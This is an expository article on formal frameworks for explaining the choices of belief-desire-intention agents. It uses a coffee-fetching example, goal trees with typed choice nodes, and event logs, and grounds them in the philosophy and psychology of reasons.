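# Explaining an autonomous agent's plans from its beliefs, desires and valuings: formal frameworks

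## Belief-desire-intention agents and the question why they acted

A belief-desire-intention agent, or BDI agent, is a computer program that chooses its actions by consulting explicit records of what it takes to be true, what it is trying to bring about and what it has committed itself to doing. Engineers have built such programs to sequence aircraft for landing, diagnose faults on the space shuttle and manage telecommunications networks. People who work alongside one sometimes need to know why it did what it did. Because the program keeps the records it acted on, another procedure can use them to compute an answer. Michael Winikoff, Virginia Dignum, Frank Dignum and several co-authors have been developing formal rules for computing these answers since 2018. Their rules also use the agent's valuings, meaning what it likes or dislikes about an action or its outcome, which an ordinary BDI agent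 lacks.

Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues (2022), in *Why Bad Coffee?*, want these answers to help people coordinate with a system, anticipate its behaviour and understand its limitations. Investigators could also consult them after an accident, as they would an aircraft's flight recorder. Most work on explainable AI concerns machine-learned models instead, as Winikoff points out in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026). Such a model typically gives one output for one input, whereas an agent acts over time in changing surroundings, so the reason for a step may be something it found out ten minutes earlier or something it intends to do next.

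### Belief, desire and intention

A belief is something the agent takes to be true of its situation, though it may be outdated or wrong. In a program, "the agent believes that the door is open" means only that the statement "the door is open" is in a store the program consults when choosing what to do. A desire is a state the agent is trying to bring about or a task it is trying to complete. Work on explanation calls this a "goal". An intention is a plan the agent has committed to carrying out.

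Ordinary speakers distinguish desires from intentions. Malle and Knobe (2001) point to the different verbs used for each (wish, hope and want for desires; decide, plan and intend for intentions) and give the example of Lisa, who wonders whether her partner merely wishes to propose to her or has decided to.

Philosophers have long asked whether intention is a separate state of mind. In 1963 Donald Davidson proposed that acting with an intention is just acting for a certain kind of reason, which consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some type and a belief that this action is of that type. On this account, someone who flips a switch to light a room needs only the desire to light it and the belief that flipping the switch will do so, not a separate intention. Davidson later recognised that this account leaves out intentions that the person has not yet acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia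 of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of a person who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book.

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman starts from such future-directed intentions. He treats them as elements of partial plans, which people settle on in advance and which then organise what they do over time. His argument that intention is more than desire plus belief rests partly on consistency. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman observes that a person who knows there is no time to both play basketball and finish a paper today can rationally want to do both, but would be making a mistake to intend to do both. He holds that, other things being equal, it should be possible to carry out all of one's intentions while one's beliefs are true, a requirement that does not apply to desires.

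Another argument comes from ties. People sometimes face options that are equally attractive given everything they want and believe, and still settle on one. From then on they act differently from someone who faced the same tie and settled on the other.

The 1987 book lists three facts about what an intention does once it exists: it controls conduct, has inertia, and feeds into further practical reasoning. Someone who intends to catch the nine o'clock train has stopped comparing trains and started working out how to get to the station. Even a strong desire to catch it would not settle the choice of train.

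Sinhababu (2013) disputes this conclusion in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, which quotes that list of three facts and argues that desire and belief can account for them wherever they hold. On this view, an intention is a desire for some outcome, held by someone who believes that a certain behaviour in a certain situation would make the outcome more likely, and who would begin that behaviour without more reasoning on coming to believe that the situation had arrived. The dispute is about how human minds happen to work, though, so it matters little to someone building a program. Sinhababu grants that an artificial intelligence could have intentions that do not consist of beliefs and desires. A programmer can give the agent a separate store for its commitments.

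### From a theory of planning to a program

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) also gives an engineering reason for that separate store, using the example of air traffic management. A system that manages arrivals has to estimate when each aircraft will land, put the aircraft in order, issue instructions to the pilots and check that they comply, all while the wind changes. It needs beliefs because no single sensor reading reveals the whole state of the airspace. It needs desires because it has objectives to meet, some of which may conflict. Rao and Georgeff argue that a function from these beliefs and desires to the best available action would still not be enough.

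The world can change while the function is still computing, or while the aircraft are already flying the course it chose. Under classical decision theory, the system would recompute after each change, which uses up time it needs for acting and may produce a result that is already out of date. A conventional program would run to the end regardless, and might finish a schedule that stopped making sense several minutes earlier. Rao and Georgeff instead have the system store its chosen course of action and reconsider it only when something significant happens. This stored course of action is the system's intentions, an idea Rao and Georgeff credit to Bratman.

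Rao and Georgeff's air-traffic system, OASIS, was on trial at Sydney airport in 1995, with up to seventy or eighty agents running at once. The agent in charge of the landing sequence kept to a sequence until it believed either that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could no longer make its assigned time. A shift in the wind alone did not make it plan a new sequence. Rao and Georgeff call this single-minded commitment. A *blindly* committed agent would refuse any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicted with its commitments, and an *open-minded* one would give up a commitment when its desires changed as well as when its beliefs did. Commitment complicates explanation somewhat, because an agent may be acting on an earlier decision based on beliefs it has since dropped.

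Rao and Georgeff had also developed a logic for such agents, in which beliefs, desires and intentions each pick out a set of possible worlds. Proving theorems in such a logic can take unlimited time, which is impractical for managing aircraft on approach, so the working systems use a simpler representation. They store beliefs as plain facts about the present, with no "or" or "if", and keep known ways of reaching goals in a library of plans. They represent each intention as a stack of plans in progress, with the current step on top. According to Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, most BDI systems still choose among fixed plans instead of inventing new ones. Many researchers now add machine-learned components to BDI agents, while developers who build agents around language models increasingly omit explicit beliefs and goals, a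 trend that Agiollo and Omicini deplore.

A fixed plan library limits what an agent can do, but it makes the agent's actions easier to explain, because the programmer has usually named every option and stated when it applies. A program can behave as if it had beliefs, desires and intentions without containing a data structure for each. Rao and Georgeff argued for representing all three explicitly, partly because this helps when the system must communicate with people.

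In 1996 Rao turned the design into a programming language, AgentSpeak, which programmers today mostly use through an interpreter called Jason. An AgentSpeak plan has three parts, which *Ex-Plan*, a 2026 workshop paper on explaining such agents, writes as trigger, context and body. The trigger is the event the plan responds to, the context is a condition the agent must believe is true before it can use the plan, and the body is the list of steps.

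### Jo's coffee, and one turn of the cycle

Winikoff and his co-authors have used the same example since their early papers. Jo, an academic visiting colleagues at another university, needs coffee. A kitchen near the office of one colleague, Ann, has a machine that dispenses poor coffee for free, but only to people with a staff card. Ann has a pod machine in her office that makes good coffee, which is also free but available only when she is in. A shop a few buildings away sells very good coffee.

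Jo cares about quality first, then about saving money, then about not walking far, but this ranking does not fully determine which coffee Jo chooses. Winikoff and colleagues describe the overriding preference as one for real coffee over coffee-like substances, so Jo avoids the kitchen whenever there is an alternative. They let the preference between Ann's good coffee and the shop's very good coffee depend on circumstances, such as how much money Jo has and how far away each place is.

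Suppose that a BDI agent plays Jo's part. One of its plans, in AgentSpeak notation, could be this:

```
+!getCoffee : haveMoney
    <- goto(shop); pay(shop); getCoffee(shop).
```

The trigger, `+!getCoffee`, is the arrival of a new goal to get coffee. The context, which follows the colon, is that the agent must believe it has money. The steps follow the arrow. The library holds two more plans with the same trigger, one for Ann's office with the context that Ann is in, and one for the kitchen with the context that a staff card is available.

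The goal arrives as an event in the agent's queue. The interpreter, the program that runs the plans, finds that all three plans have a matching trigger and checks their contexts against the agent's beliefs. The agent knows that Ann has gone to a meeting, so the interpreter rules out the office plan. The agent has money and can get a card, so the shop plan and the kitchen plan remain. The interpreter picks the shop plan and adopts it, which makes it an intention, and runs the first step, `goto(shop)`. It then takes in any new events, removes goals that the agent has achieved or can no longer achieve, and repeats the cycle, with `pay(shop)` as the next step.

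A step can also be a goal. If the agent had chosen the kitchen, its first step would have been to get a staff card. That goal would have entered the queue as a new event, and the interpreter would have looked for plans to meet it in the same way, stacking the plan for the card on top of the plan for the coffee.

This account doesn't explain why the agent picked the shop over the kitchen, since both contexts held. AgentSpeak leaves the choice to a selection function that the programmer can supply, and by default Jason takes the first usable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. For an agent that works like that, a truthful answer to "why the shop?" would be that the shop plan came earlier in the file, which doesn't help anybody who wants to understand Jo.

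### Valuings, and the problem to solve

What is missing is a record of what the agent prefers, which Winikoff and colleagues represent with valuings, a concept from the psychologist Bertram Malle. In the definition they adopt, valuings "directly indicate the positive or negative affect toward the action or its outcome". Malle's *F.EX* (2000), a manual for classifying the explanations people give of behaviour, distinguishes valuings from desires, which can be fulfilled, and beliefs, which can be true or false. Liking the music is a valuing because it cannot be fulfilled and cannot be true or false. Classification depends on more than the verb. Malle counts "I would like to get to know her better" as a desire, since it means "I want to", but "she liked how they played" as a valuing.

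Wanting coffee is a desire, and the kitchen machine comes close enough to fulfilling it that the agent has a plan for going there. Rating the shop's coffee above the kitchen's is a valuing. A valuing can distinguish between two options that serve the same desire, which the desire alone cannot do.

A value, such as health or thrift, is more lasting and more general than the valuings that arise from it in particular situations. For example, an agent that values both good coffee and saving money may prefer free, bad coffee in the last days before payday and expensive, good coffee a week later. The change in situation reverses its valuing of the two coffees without changing its values. The frameworks therefore represent a valuing as a preference between options in a given situation, not as a fixed ranking of those options.

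Winikoff and his colleagues set out to answer the question "why did you do X?", where X is an action, in a way that the person asking can follow. They compute the answer from the agent's known plans and preferences, its trace (the recorded sequence of what it did), and what it believed when it made its choices. If X does not occur in the trace, Winikoff's answer is "I didn't". If X is the walk to the shop, a reasonable answer would be that the agent had money, that Ann was out, and that it preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's.

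Even that short answer combines facts about three plans. The plan the agent chose required money, which it had. Ann's absence ruled out a second plan, and the preference concerns a third, which the agent could have used but passed over. The interpreter's complete log would contain all of this, but it would be hard to find among every other belief the interpreter checked. "I wanted coffee" is short and true, but it fits all three plans equally well, so it doesn't explain why the agent chose the shop.

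The actions alone would not explain the agent's choice either. Suppose Jo's agent ends up at the kitchen machine. It may have gone there because it had no money and Ann was out, or because payday was a week off and it had decided to put up with bad coffee. The trace of actions is the same in both cases. Someone who asks why it went there wants to know which reason applied, and can find out only from the agent's beliefs and valuings.

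## What an explanation by reasons has to capture

An explanation can cite beliefs and valuings the agent holds and still be wrong, because the agent may not have acted on them. Suppose Jo's agent prefers free coffee and short walks, and the kitchen machine is both free and nearby. If the agent compared only prices when it chose the kitchen, "it was close" appeals to a preference the agent has but doesn't explain the trip.

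### Having a reason and acting on it

Davidson made this point about people in his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". One of his examples is a man who exercises, wants to lose weight and thinks that exercise will help. All of this could be true of a man who exercises only because he enjoys the company at the gym. Davidson argues that to get from "he exercised *and* he wanted to lose weight" to "he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight", one has to add that the desire and the belief caused the exercise.

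Many philosophers of the time denied that reasons are causes. Some of them, influenced by Wittgenstein, thought that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern, as when an onlooker comes to see a driver's raised arm as a signal. Davidson agreed that reasons do this, but thought it left the "because" unexplained. A driver approaching a turn may know that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is how to do it, yet raise his arm for some other reason. Jeff Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, takes Davidson's main argument to be that there is no real alternative to a causal reading, which is weaker than a proof. This matters less for a program, since a programmer can check which records the interpreter consulted when it picked a plan.

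However, a desire and a belief can cause a movement without being the agent's reasons for it. Speaks quotes an example from a later essay of Davidson's, about a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he never chose to let go. To be his reasons, they would have to cause it "in the right way", which is hard to define. Something similar could happen in software if an agent had so many beliefs to check that a timer ran out and started a default plan. The beliefs would have helped to cause the default plan, but they would not be the agent's reasons for it. An explanation by reasons therefore has to trace the causes through the step at which the agent chose.

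An explanation by reasons also has to explain the action under the right description. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch to light the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. These are descriptions of the same action, but his wish for light explains the flipping and not the alerting. Similarly, a delivery robot that takes a detour to avoid wet paint may block a corridor. Its goals explain the detour, but someone who asks "why did you block the corridor?" needs to be told that the robot didn't intend to block it.

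### The agent's reason and a good reason

An agent may act for a reason that nobody else would accept. Davidson imagines a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint who never thinks, even as he gives in, that it would be worth doing. The yen still explains why he drinks it. Davidson allows that every reason justifies an action in a thin sense, because it shows that from the agent's point of view there was something to be said for acting. It doesn't follow that the action was sensible, or that the agent had its facts right.

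If a person steps on someone's toes in retaliation, their belief that the other person did it first explains the act, even if that belief is false. Similarly, Jo's agent might walk to Ann's office believing that she is in, when she has left for a meeting. The agent can explain the walk by saying "I believed Ann was in." If it said only "Ann was out," the user would learn that the walk was wasted but not why the agent went.

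Philosophers disagree about what the reason is in such a case. Hans-Johann Glock contrasts Davidson's view, on which reasons are states of believing and desiring, with the view that reasons are *what* the person believes or desires, which are facts or states of affairs outside the mind. On the second view, the agent's reason for going would be Ann's presence in her office, which is awkward when she wasn't there. People who build explanation software can mostly ignore this dispute, because the program had access only to its own stored beliefs. An explanation of its choice has to start from those beliefs, including any false ones.

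### Reasons, causal histories and enabling factors

Whereas Davidson worked from examples, Malle has studied the explanations people actually give, most fully in his book *How the Mind Explains Behavior* (2004). Malle (2005), in *Folk Theory of Mind*, holds that people begin by sorting behaviour into intentional and unintentional. They count an action as intentional if the person wanted an outcome, believed the action would lead to it, intended the action, had the skill for it and was aware of carrying out the intention. For unintentional behaviour they cite causes, as in "Anne yawned because she hadn't slept enough". For intentional behaviour they can give three kinds of explanation, which Malle calls reasons, causal histories of reasons, and enabling factors.

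Malle's coding manual turns this into a procedure. If the speaker regards the behaviour as intentional, the coder asks whether the explanation accounts for why the person formed the intention or only for how the action succeeded. "She hit her free throws because she had practiced them all week" explains only the success, so the practice is an enabling factor. If the explanation accounts for the intention, the coder asks whether the person had the cited factor in mind when forming it. If so, the factor is a reason. Otherwise it belongs to the causal history of the person's reasons.

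Knobe and Malle (2002), in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, illustrate the last step with Jessie, who punishes her son. "She thought that he was the one who broke the window" gives her reason. "She is a tyrant" may be just as true, but Jessie did not think "I am a tyrant, so I should punish my son". Her character helps explain how she came to have her reasons. The same words can give a reason for one action and background for another. In Malle's manual, "because she was hungry" gives Anne's reason for stealing peaches, since she presumably wanted to stop being hungry. If Anne invited Ben to lunch, her hunger is only background, because it doesn't explain why she asked Ben.

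The distinctions apply to software reasonably well. If Jo's agent slips on a wet floor, the explanation is a cause. If it chose the shop plan because that plan came first in the file, the file order is part of the causal history, as is everything else about how the programmer wrote the library. "I had money" is harder to classify. Malle's manual treats a lack of money as a reason for turning down a salesman, but borrowed money as an enabling factor when Mary buys a car. Winikoff and colleagues include "I had money" in the agent's answer about the shop. The agent checked that belief before choosing, which makes it a reason by Malle's test. A listener could still take it as an answer to "how could you afford it?" and want to know why the agent went.

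### The evidence for Malle's distinctions

Some of the evidence is linguistic. Malle holds that reasons must be subjective, meaning that the agent was aware of them. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) describes a test for this. "Anne invited Ben for dinner because he had helped her paint her room" makes sense as an explanation until the speaker adds that Anne was not aware he had helped. A causal history doesn't require such awareness, since Jessie can be a tyrant without knowing it. Reasons must also be rational, but only in the sense that they make the action reasonable given what the agent wanted and believed. "Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well" meets this condition. "Anne was nervous because she wanted to do well" cites the same desire but doesn't imply that she chose to be nervous because of it.

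In experimental work reported by Malle, people rated how intentional 20 behaviours were. Their ratings predicted whether others would explain those behaviours by reasons or by causes, with a correlation of at least 0.90. When people regard a behaviour as intentional, they give reasons about 80% of the time.

These categories should also pick up something that older ones miss, which is a harder test. Psychologists had long divided explanations into those that cite the person and those that cite the situation, and had expected people to attribute their own behaviour to the situation and other people's to character. Malle's review of 173 studies found that the average difference between how people explained their own behaviour and other people's was close to zero. Malle and colleagues suggest that the division itself is the problem. "She yelled at him because he broke the window" and "she yelled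 at him because it was so hot outside" both cite the situation, but only the broken window was her reason for yelling.

In the first of their six studies, 139 students recalled their most recent attempts to explain their own behaviour and someone else's, and wrote down the explanations. Coders then classified 438 explanations of 216 behaviours. For intentional behaviour, the students gave an average of 1.31 reasons when explaining themselves and 0.70 when explaining others. They gave fewer causal histories for themselves (0.62) than for others (1.14). When the same answers were sorted into person and situation causes, explanations of oneself and of others did not reliably differ. The result fits the idea that people usually know their own reasons and have to guess at other people's.

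These studies show which explanations people give, not whether they are true. People have motives for choosing one kind of explanation over another. Malle describes a racquetball player who hits an opponent and says "I didn't see you", which presents the blow as an accident and reduces the blame. In the sixth study, ordinary observers gave 1.04 reasons on average, while observers in an impression-management condition gave 1.81, about as many as people gave when explaining their own actions. Reasons make a person look thoughtful, and a framework that copied human explanations in every respect would also copy the habit of choosing them to make an impression. A framework should therefore borrow the concepts people use but take the content of its explanations from the agent's records.

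### Are valuings a third kind of reason?

Malle distinguishes three kinds of reason: beliefs, desires and valuings. His main argument for separating valuings is that they can't be fulfilled, as desires can, or be true or false, as beliefs can. In his manual, he also observes that English speakers often report a belief or desire without a verb like "thought" or "wanted", as in "I applauded because the show was good" or "I drove fast to be on time". Valuings almost always include a verb such as "like", "love" or "enjoy". The few exceptions he found were phrases such as "it's fun to".

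Davidson's scheme does not need valuings as a third kind alongside beliefs and desires. The favourable attitude in his pair covers wanting, prizing, holding dear and finding agreeable, and he sees nothing unnatural in treating all of these as forms of wanting. On this view, Jo's liking for good coffee is the same kind of attitude as the desire for coffee, and still needs a belief to connect it with the shop. Others would reduce a valuing to a belief that something is good. Malle's own examples show how similar the two can be. He codes "she thought the performance was excellent" as a belief and "she liked how they played" as a valuing, though either would explain the same applause. The best reply is that a person can have one without the other. A music critic can judge a performance excellent and be bored by it, and plenty of people enjoy films they think are bad.

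The experiments provide limited evidence here. Malle and colleagues coded valuings separately in 2007, but only to get a cleaner comparison between beliefs and desires, and they say they were not interested in valuings themselves. Malle's account of intentional action requires a desire and a belief, and mentions valuings among the further reasons that people give in addition to these or instead of them. So there is a fair case that people talk about valuings differently, but a much weaker one that valuings are a separate ingredient of every choice.

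For someone designing an agent, it is more useful to ask what the agent needs the record for. In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock uses values both to select goals and to decide which plans to adopt. A plan that will achieve its goal may still be a poor one because of its side effects and other drawbacks. Jo's desire for coffee fits all three plans, so a defender of Davidson could add more desires, say for saving money and for drinking good coffee. But the kitchen and the shop satisfy different ones, so the agent would also need to know which desire matters more today. It has to store that information somewhere, and an ordinary AgentSpeak plan has no place for it. It makes little difference to the program whether we call this information a valuing or the relative strength of two desires, but an explanation that omits it will not explain the choice.

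### Emotions, habits and obligations

Some familiar explanations don't fit neatly into any of the three kinds. Malle's manual classifies emotions differently depending on how they are described. "He was scared" is causal history, because the fear set off whatever reasons he had, but "he was scared she would hurt him" is a belief, and "she was angry at him" is a valuing. Pain also counts as a valuing, as when a patient calls the nurse because it hurts. Malle and colleagues treat mindless habits as causal history, since a person can act out of habit without considering the habit a reason to act. "I had to" usually counts as a desire, because the speaker is assumed to want to meet the obligation, but "I have to finish my paper" counts as a belief. This treatment of obligations is rather strained, and some frameworks represent norms separately.

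Most BDI agents have no moods, but Jason's default of taking the first usable plan works something like a habit. Beliefs, desires and valuings cannot explain a choice made that way, so an explanation limited to them should not include an invented preference for the chosen plan.

### Do people explain robots in the same way?

The work above concerns how people explain human behavior, but Winikoff and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that people also use beliefs and desires to explain robots: Thellman and colleagues (2017) and de Graaf and Malle's *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019). This supports explaining an autonomous agent's plans in these familiar terms.

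Malle points out that people readily see agents in very simple displays, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944 with moving triangles. People's readiness to describe a robot in terms of beliefs and desires is therefore not evidence that the terms are true of it. People who attribute wishes to a triangle may also accept a fluent but invented story about a robot's motives. With a BDI agent, unlike the triangle, anyone who doubts that it believed a door was open can check its belief store.

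### Five requirements

A framework that computes reasons should therefore meet the following requirements.

1. It should be faithful, as Davidson's argument demands. The reasons it gives must be those that produced the choice, and a preference that played no part should stay out of the answer even if it makes the agent look better.

2. It should take the agent's own view, mistakes included, which is Malle's condition of subjectivity. In practice the framework needs the beliefs the agent held when it chose. If it reads the store when the user asks the question, it may find that the agent has since learned that Ann was out, and report a belief that would have kept the agent away from her office.

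3. It should be sensitive to the alternatives. Malle and colleagues note that beliefs, more than desires, carry details such as the options a person rejected. Sometimes the user will name an alternative, as in "why the shop and not the kitchen?", and the answer should then address that one.

4. It should be complete enough for the listener to work out the rest. Davidson remarks that a sailor who eases the jib because it will stop the mainsail from backing needn't add that he wants to stop it. Malle likewise observes that speakers often give a single reason and trust the audience to supply the others. They can do so because they share a great deal with their audience. A visitor who doesn't know that the kitchen machine requires a staff card will need to hear about the card.

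5. It should be intelligible to the person who asked. Winikoff and colleagues use beliefs, desires and valuings because people already explain one another in these terms. Familiar terms don't guarantee a clear answer, however. A list of forty true beliefs would be in the right vocabulary and still be useless, so this requirement limits how far a framework can go in meeting the previous one, and only tests on readers can show where the balance lies.

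## Writing the agent's beliefs, desires and plans as a goal tree

An AgentSpeak file does not group Jo's three ways of getting coffee as alternatives. An explanation has to mention options the agent did not choose, so it helps to have them in one place. Winikoff and colleagues therefore describe the agent as a goal tree, which breaks a goal down into sub-goals, alternative options and finally actions.

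### What a goal tree contains

Every node in the tree has a name. In the 2018 version of the framework, the node itself takes one of four forms:

```
G ::= A                    an action
    | Seq(G1, ..., Gn)     do all of these, in this order
    | And(G1, ..., Gn)     do all of these, in any order
    | Or(O1, ..., On)      choose one of these options

Oi = (Ci, Gi)              an option: a condition and a sub-goal
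```

The option condition, C, is what the agent must believe for an option to be available. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards. Both are lists of facts, such as having a coffee pod and being at the office, with no "or" or "not". Options can also have value annotations, which are labels that record their effects on the things the agent cares about.

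The tree describes what the agent could do. Explaining what it did in a particular run also requires the trace of that run and, for each node N, the set of beliefs the agent held just before it started on N, written B(N).

The agent's desires are the goals on the nodes above its current action. The path from the top of the tree to the current action has the same function as the stack of plans in a BDI interpreter, although no node is labelled "intention".

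### The coffee tree in full

Jo's agent has this tree, where "pre" and "post" give each action's precondition and postcondition:

- `getCoffee`: choose one
  - if `staffCardAvailable`, then `getKitchenCoffee`: do in order
    - `getStaffCard`: choose one
      - if `ownCard`, then `getOwnCard` (pre: `ownCard`; post: `haveCard`)
      - if `colleagueAvailable`, then `getOthersCard` (pre: `colleagueAvailable`; post: `haveCard`)
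    - `goto(kitchen)` (pre: none; post: `at(kitchen)`)
    - `getCoffee(kitchen)` (pre: `haveCard` and `at(kitchen)`; post: `haveCoffee`)
  - if `AnnInOffice`, then `getOfficeCoffee`: do in order
    - `goto(office)` (pre: none; post: `at(office)`)
    - `getPod` (pre: `AnnInOffice`; post: `havePod`)
    - `getCoffee(office)` (pre: `havePod` and `at(office)`; post: `haveCoffee`)
  - if `haveMoney`, then `getShopCoffee`: do in order
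    - `goto(shop)` (pre: none; post: `at(shop)`)
    - `pay(shop)` (pre: `haveMoney`; post: none)
    - `getCoffee(shop)` (pre: `at(shop)`; post: `haveCoffee`)

Some facts appear both as an option condition and as a precondition. For example, the agent checks that Ann is in when it chooses where to go, and she must still be in when it reaches for a pod, because she may leave during the walk.

The tree's conditions also don't make getting the coffee depend on paying for it. `pay(shop)` has no postcondition, and `getCoffee(shop)` requires only that Jo is at the shop. Jo pays first only because the tree puts the steps in that order.

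### One run that succeeds and one that fails

The agent runs the tree from the top. It performs an action if the precondition holds. It carries out all the children of a sequence or an unordered set. At a choice, it picks one option whose condition it believes. If nothing goes wrong, the coffee tree allows four sequences of actions: two through the kitchen (one for each way of getting a card), one through Ann's office and one through the shop.

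Suppose Jo has a staff card and some money, a colleague could also lend a card, and Ann is out. At `getCoffee`, the kitchen and shop options are available and the office option is not. The agent picks the kitchen. The first step of that option, `getStaffCard`, is another choice, and both of its options are available. The agent picks `getOwnCard`, so the trace is `getOwnCard`, `goto(kitchen)`, `getCoffee(kitchen)`. The trace doesn't show that the agent could have gone to the shop. An explainer needs the tree, B(getCoffee) and B(getStaffCard) to recover the two choices.

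In the second run, the agent believes that Ann is in and picks her office. By the time it arrives, she has left for a meeting. `goto(office)` has succeeded, but the precondition of `getPod` is now false, so `getPod` fails. The agent then moves up to the parent node, `getOfficeCoffee`, which also fails because it is a sequence and one of its steps has failed. The next node up, `getCoffee`, is a choice, so the agent can try another option there. It picks the shop and gets its coffee.

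Some failures stop lower in the tree. If the agent had chosen the kitchen and set out to borrow a card from a colleague who had just gone home, `getOthersCard` would have failed. The node directly above it is a choice, so the agent would have tried its own card next and kept to its plan for the kitchen. `getStaffCard` would fail only if no way of getting a card remained. `getKitchenCoffee` would then fail too, and the agent would return to the choice between kitchen, office and shop. If every option at the top fails, the goal of getting coffee also fails.

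The trace of the second run is `goto(office)`, `getPod`, `goto(shop)`, `pay(shop)`, `getCoffee(shop)`. It must mark `getPod` as failed, or Jo would seem to have collected a pod in Ann's office and then walked to a shop to buy coffee. Marking the action is enough, since the tree determines which goals failed with it. Jo has still walked to the office and makes the second choice from there, with different beliefs and different distances to the kitchen and the shop.

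### Three kinds of choice

In the 2018 grammar, a choice node doesn't record how the agent chooses. Winikoff made this more precise in 2026 by giving each goal node one of five types:

| Type | What the agent does with the node's children |
|---|---|
| `all` | carries out every child, in any order |
| `seq` | carries out every child, in the listed order |
| `one` | picks any child whose condition holds |
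| `sone` | goes down the list and picks the first child whose condition holds |
| `xone` | picks the only child whose condition can hold in that situation |

The first two are the old And and Seq. The other three divide the old Or, which changes which facts are reasons.

Suppose the agent goes to Ann's office when it has money but can't get a staff card. If `getCoffee` is a `one` node, its reasons for that choice are that Ann was in, that no staff card was available, and that it preferred Ann's coffee to the shop's. If `getCoffee` is a `sone` node with the kitchen first, the office second and the shop third, the agent ruled out the kitchen, found that Ann was in and did not consider the shop, so the answer should include neither the money nor a preference. If `getCoffee` were an `xone` node, "Ann was in" would be enough, because it would imply that the other two options were unavailable.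 That type would be a mistake here, since Ann can be in while Jo has money.

Jason's default rule for picking a plan amounts to a `sone` node. Modelling it as a `one` node would produce explanations that contain preferences the agent never had. The faithfulness of an explanation therefore depends partly on choosing the right node types, and the explanation procedure cannot detect a wrong choice.

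`xone` nodes are particularly easy to get wrong. *Ex-Plan* includes the AgentSpeak code of a household robot that fetches beer for its owner. One plan moves the robot towards the fridge if it is not at the fridge. Another moves it towards the owner if it has a beer and is not with the owner. A robot carrying a beer across the room meets both conditions, but a person drawing the tree might well mark the plans as exclusive because they look like two stages of one errand. With Jason's default, the robot would use the plan that comes first in the file and go back to the fridge. An explanation based on an `xone` node would give "I was not at the fridge" as the reason and omit that the robot could have moved towards the owner instead, which is what a puzzled owner would ask about.

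### Turning a plan library into a tree

Much of the tree can be read off an AgentSpeak program. These five plans cover the coffee example:

```
+!getCoffee : staffCardAvailable
    <- !getStaffCard; goto(kitchen); getCoffee(kitchen).
+!getCoffee : annInOffice
    <- goto(office); getPod; getCoffee(office).
+!getCoffee : haveMoney
    <- goto(shop); pay(shop); getCoffee(shop).
+!getStaffCard : ownCard            <- getOwnCard.
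+!getStaffCard : colleagueAvailable <- getOthersCard.
```

All plans with the same trigger become the options of one choice node. Each plan's context becomes the option's condition, and its body becomes a sequence. Where a body posts a goal, as the first plan does with `!getStaffCard`, the choice node for that goal takes its place in the sequence. The result alternates between choices and sequences, which Winikoff calls the traditional structure of a BDI tree.

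The plans don't include each action's preconditions and postconditions, so someone has to add them by hand. Plans triggered by a new belief instead of a goal also need some care. The beer robot starts its errand when it comes to believe that its owner has asked for a beer, so the root of that errand's tree is an event rather than a goal the robot already had.

Failure handling is more awkward to translate. The tree has one built-in rule: climb to the nearest choice and try something else. Languages in Jason's family let the programmer write separate plans for failure. In JaKtA, for example, which uses Jason's plan format, a plus sign before a trigger marks a new goal or belief, and a minus sign marks a failure or deletion. A plan for a failure might try another route, apologise to the user or do nothing. Someone translating such a program has to check whether its failure plans do what the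 tree's rule would do, and represent them separately if they don't.

None of this is much work for a small agent. The coffee tree has 15 nodes, and a tree for a pancake-making robot, which Winikoff used as a model for generating test cases, has 22. One real-world application, described by Burmeister and colleagues, has a goal tree of 57 nodes. Trees can become large quickly as they get deeper, though. The developers of the framework tested its speed on artificial trees, in which every choice has j options and every option is a sequence of k smaller trees. A tree of depth 0 is a single action, so n(0) = 1, and each further level gives

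n(d+1) = 1 + j + j·k·n(d)

The 1 counts the choice node, j counts its options, and the last term counts everything below them. With j = k = 2, there are 7 nodes at depth 1, 31 at depth 2 and 127 at depth 3. At depth 5 there are 2,047, which would be tedious to annotate by hand.

### What the agent has to record

*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review of the field, describes the usual arrangement as a log of all the agent's earlier mental states and actions, from which a procedure later selects the beliefs and goals to mention. The tree method needs only the actions in order, with the failed ones marked, and a record of which option conditions the agent believed at the moment of each choice.

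The plan the agent was following is also useful to record, because actions don't always reveal it. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) uses traces that list the state of the world before and after every action. A plan counts as a possible source of a step if its condition held, its goal was still unachieved and the agent performed its action. Even then, two plans can fit the same step. For example, if an agent walks to the shop and somebody stops it at the door, the trace alone can't show whether it was going to buy coffee or a sandwich.

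Engineers can collect these records without rewriting the agent. In *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) attach a logging component to each Jason agent. It records what the agent perceives, the messages it receives, changes to its beliefs and plan library, and each plan it selects. It also records the creation, suspension and removal of goals and intentions, and whether each action finished or failed. A second component turns these events into sentences, either in Jason's terms for developers or in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions for designers. Yan and colleagues have left a third level, in the everyday terms of end users, for later work.

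A log of changes takes less space than a full copy of the beliefs at every choice, and replaying the changes gives the same information. But the log must record events in their exact order. In the beer robot's log, the robot reaches the fridge, loses the belief that there is beer inside and selects the plan for ordering more, all within its eighth reasoning cycle. If the log put the selection before the change in belief, the robot would seem to have ordered beer while it believed the fridge was stocked.

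### A tree, or just the plans and the log?

A log this detailed could make the goal tree unnecessary. *Ex-Plan* works directly from the AgentSpeak plans and the event log. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) also uses traces that encode beliefs, plans and external events, and it gives the human a trace as well, so that the two can be compared.

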